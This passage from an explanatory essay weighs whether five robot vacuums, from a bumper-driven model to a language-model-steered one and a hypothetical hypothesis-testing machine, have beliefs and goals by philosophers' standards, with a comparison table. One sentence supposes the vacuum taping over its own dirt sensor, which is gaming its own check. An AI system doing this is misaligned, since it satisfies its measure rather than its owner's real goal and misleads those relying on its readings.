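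Dretske would ask what the particular robot had learned for itself. Berman and colleagues found that practice runs helped models plan a path through an easy L-shaped hallway, and that Mythos Preview needed only one run. A state formed through such practice might pass Dretske's test. Davidson's requirement of language no longer rules out the machine so easily, though writing "docking failed" doesn't prove that a model understands what a mistake is.

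The whole system, including the map, is best described as having beliefs and goals, some of which guide its actions unreliably. A good test would be to tell the model that the kitchen door is closed and then give it five errands, only some of which involve the kitchen. If the information affected its written replies but not its routes, we would have little reason to call it a belief of the robot.

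### The hypothesis-testing vacuum

This machine is hypothetical, but some of its abilities now exist in separate real machines. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* describes HomeBody, a system from Stanford and Caltech in which GPT-6 Astra controls a humanoid robot. The robot explored a kitchen it had never seen and built a simulated copy, which served as its memory for things out of view. When someone asked for their medicine without saying where it was, the robot searched its stored images and found the right drawer. If its hand misses an object, the robot tries another grip or moves its feet, and if that fails, Astra makes a new plan.

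HomeBody has carried out two tasks in one laboratory kitchen, with long pauses between movements. Rivière and Denain (2026) warn in *Where Autonomy Works* that a robot may appear to have mastered a task in a demonstration but perform it unreliably in ordinary use. Even so, HomeBody used one stored model for several goals and changed its method after a failure.

The imaginary vacuum can also work out unfamiliar rules. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles whose rules and goals the player has to discover. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it with a setup that preserved its reasoning between steps, and at most 62.7% under the standard conditions. It needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. A model that can do this could plausibly discover from a camera image that its vacuum was spraying paint, but the puzzles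 don't test whether it can handle physical problems such as slipping wheels or dirty lenses.

If the hypothesis-testing vacuum works as SforSingularity described, it controls the cleanliness of the floor, and it has a model in all three senses, because it calculates what its inertial sensors should register in a situation it only suspects. It also meets McCarthy's, Dennett's and Bennett's standards. No one in the thread specified whether its final goal could change. If it couldn't, the mapping vacuum would be more flexible in this respect, since its owner can send it to any room.

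Two discoveries would count against the view that the adaptive vacuum has beliefs and the goal of a clean floor. If engineers had programmed each of its responses separately, it would only be a better version of the vacuum with added sensors. And if it taped over its own dirt sensor, its goal would be a low dirt reading rather than a clean floor.

### The five machines compared

In the table, D marks an entry based on documented behaviour or design, I marks an inference from the design, and S marks a stipulation. An answer under a standard has the same mark as the weakest fact it depends on. The table omits Searle's standard because that standard gives the same answer for every machine that runs on a program.

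| | Simple | Sensor-added | Mapping | Steered by a language model | Hypothesis-testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbances it withstands | Obstacles (D) | Also lifting: it stops (D) and restarts (S) | Also closed doors, if it replans (I) | Many unfamiliar layouts, but few sudden changes (D) | All five tricks (S) |
| Controlled variable | State of the bumper (I) | State of the bumper (I) | Recorded coverage (I) | Often its own arrival, in 2025 (I) | Cleanliness of the floor (S) |
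| Model by correlation | Yes (D) | Yes (D) | Yes (D) | Yes (D) | Yes (S) |
| Model by structure | No (D) | No (I) | Yes (D) | Yes, in its map (D) | Yes (S) |
| Model by use | No (D) | No (I) | Yes, for places (I) | Yes, but poorly in 2025 (D) | Yes (S) |
| Stored information can serve a new goal | Nothing stored (D) | No (I) | Yes (D) | Yes (D) | For new means; final goal unspecified (S) |
| McCarthy | Very simple beliefs (I) | Very simple beliefs (I) | Yes (I) | Yes (D) | Yes (S) |
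| Dennett | Minimal (I) | Minimal (I) | Yes, for places (I) | Yes, with lapses (D) | Yes (S) |
| Bennett | No (D) | No (I) | Doubtful (I) | Yes (D) | Yes (S) |
| Dretske | No (D) | No (D) | No, if engineers programmed the map's use (I) | Only for what this robot learned (I) | Only for what it learned (S) |
| Davidson | No (D) | No (D) | No (I) | Unclear (D) | Unclear (S) |
| Verdict | No beliefs or desires | No beliefs or desires | Beliefs about places, goals about destinations | Beliefs and goals that guide it unreliably | Beliefs and goals |
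| What would change it | Turning before it reaches a remembered table | Checking the wheel signal against other sensors | Ignoring a false wall added to its map | Routes that ignore what it has been told | A separate installed response for each trick |
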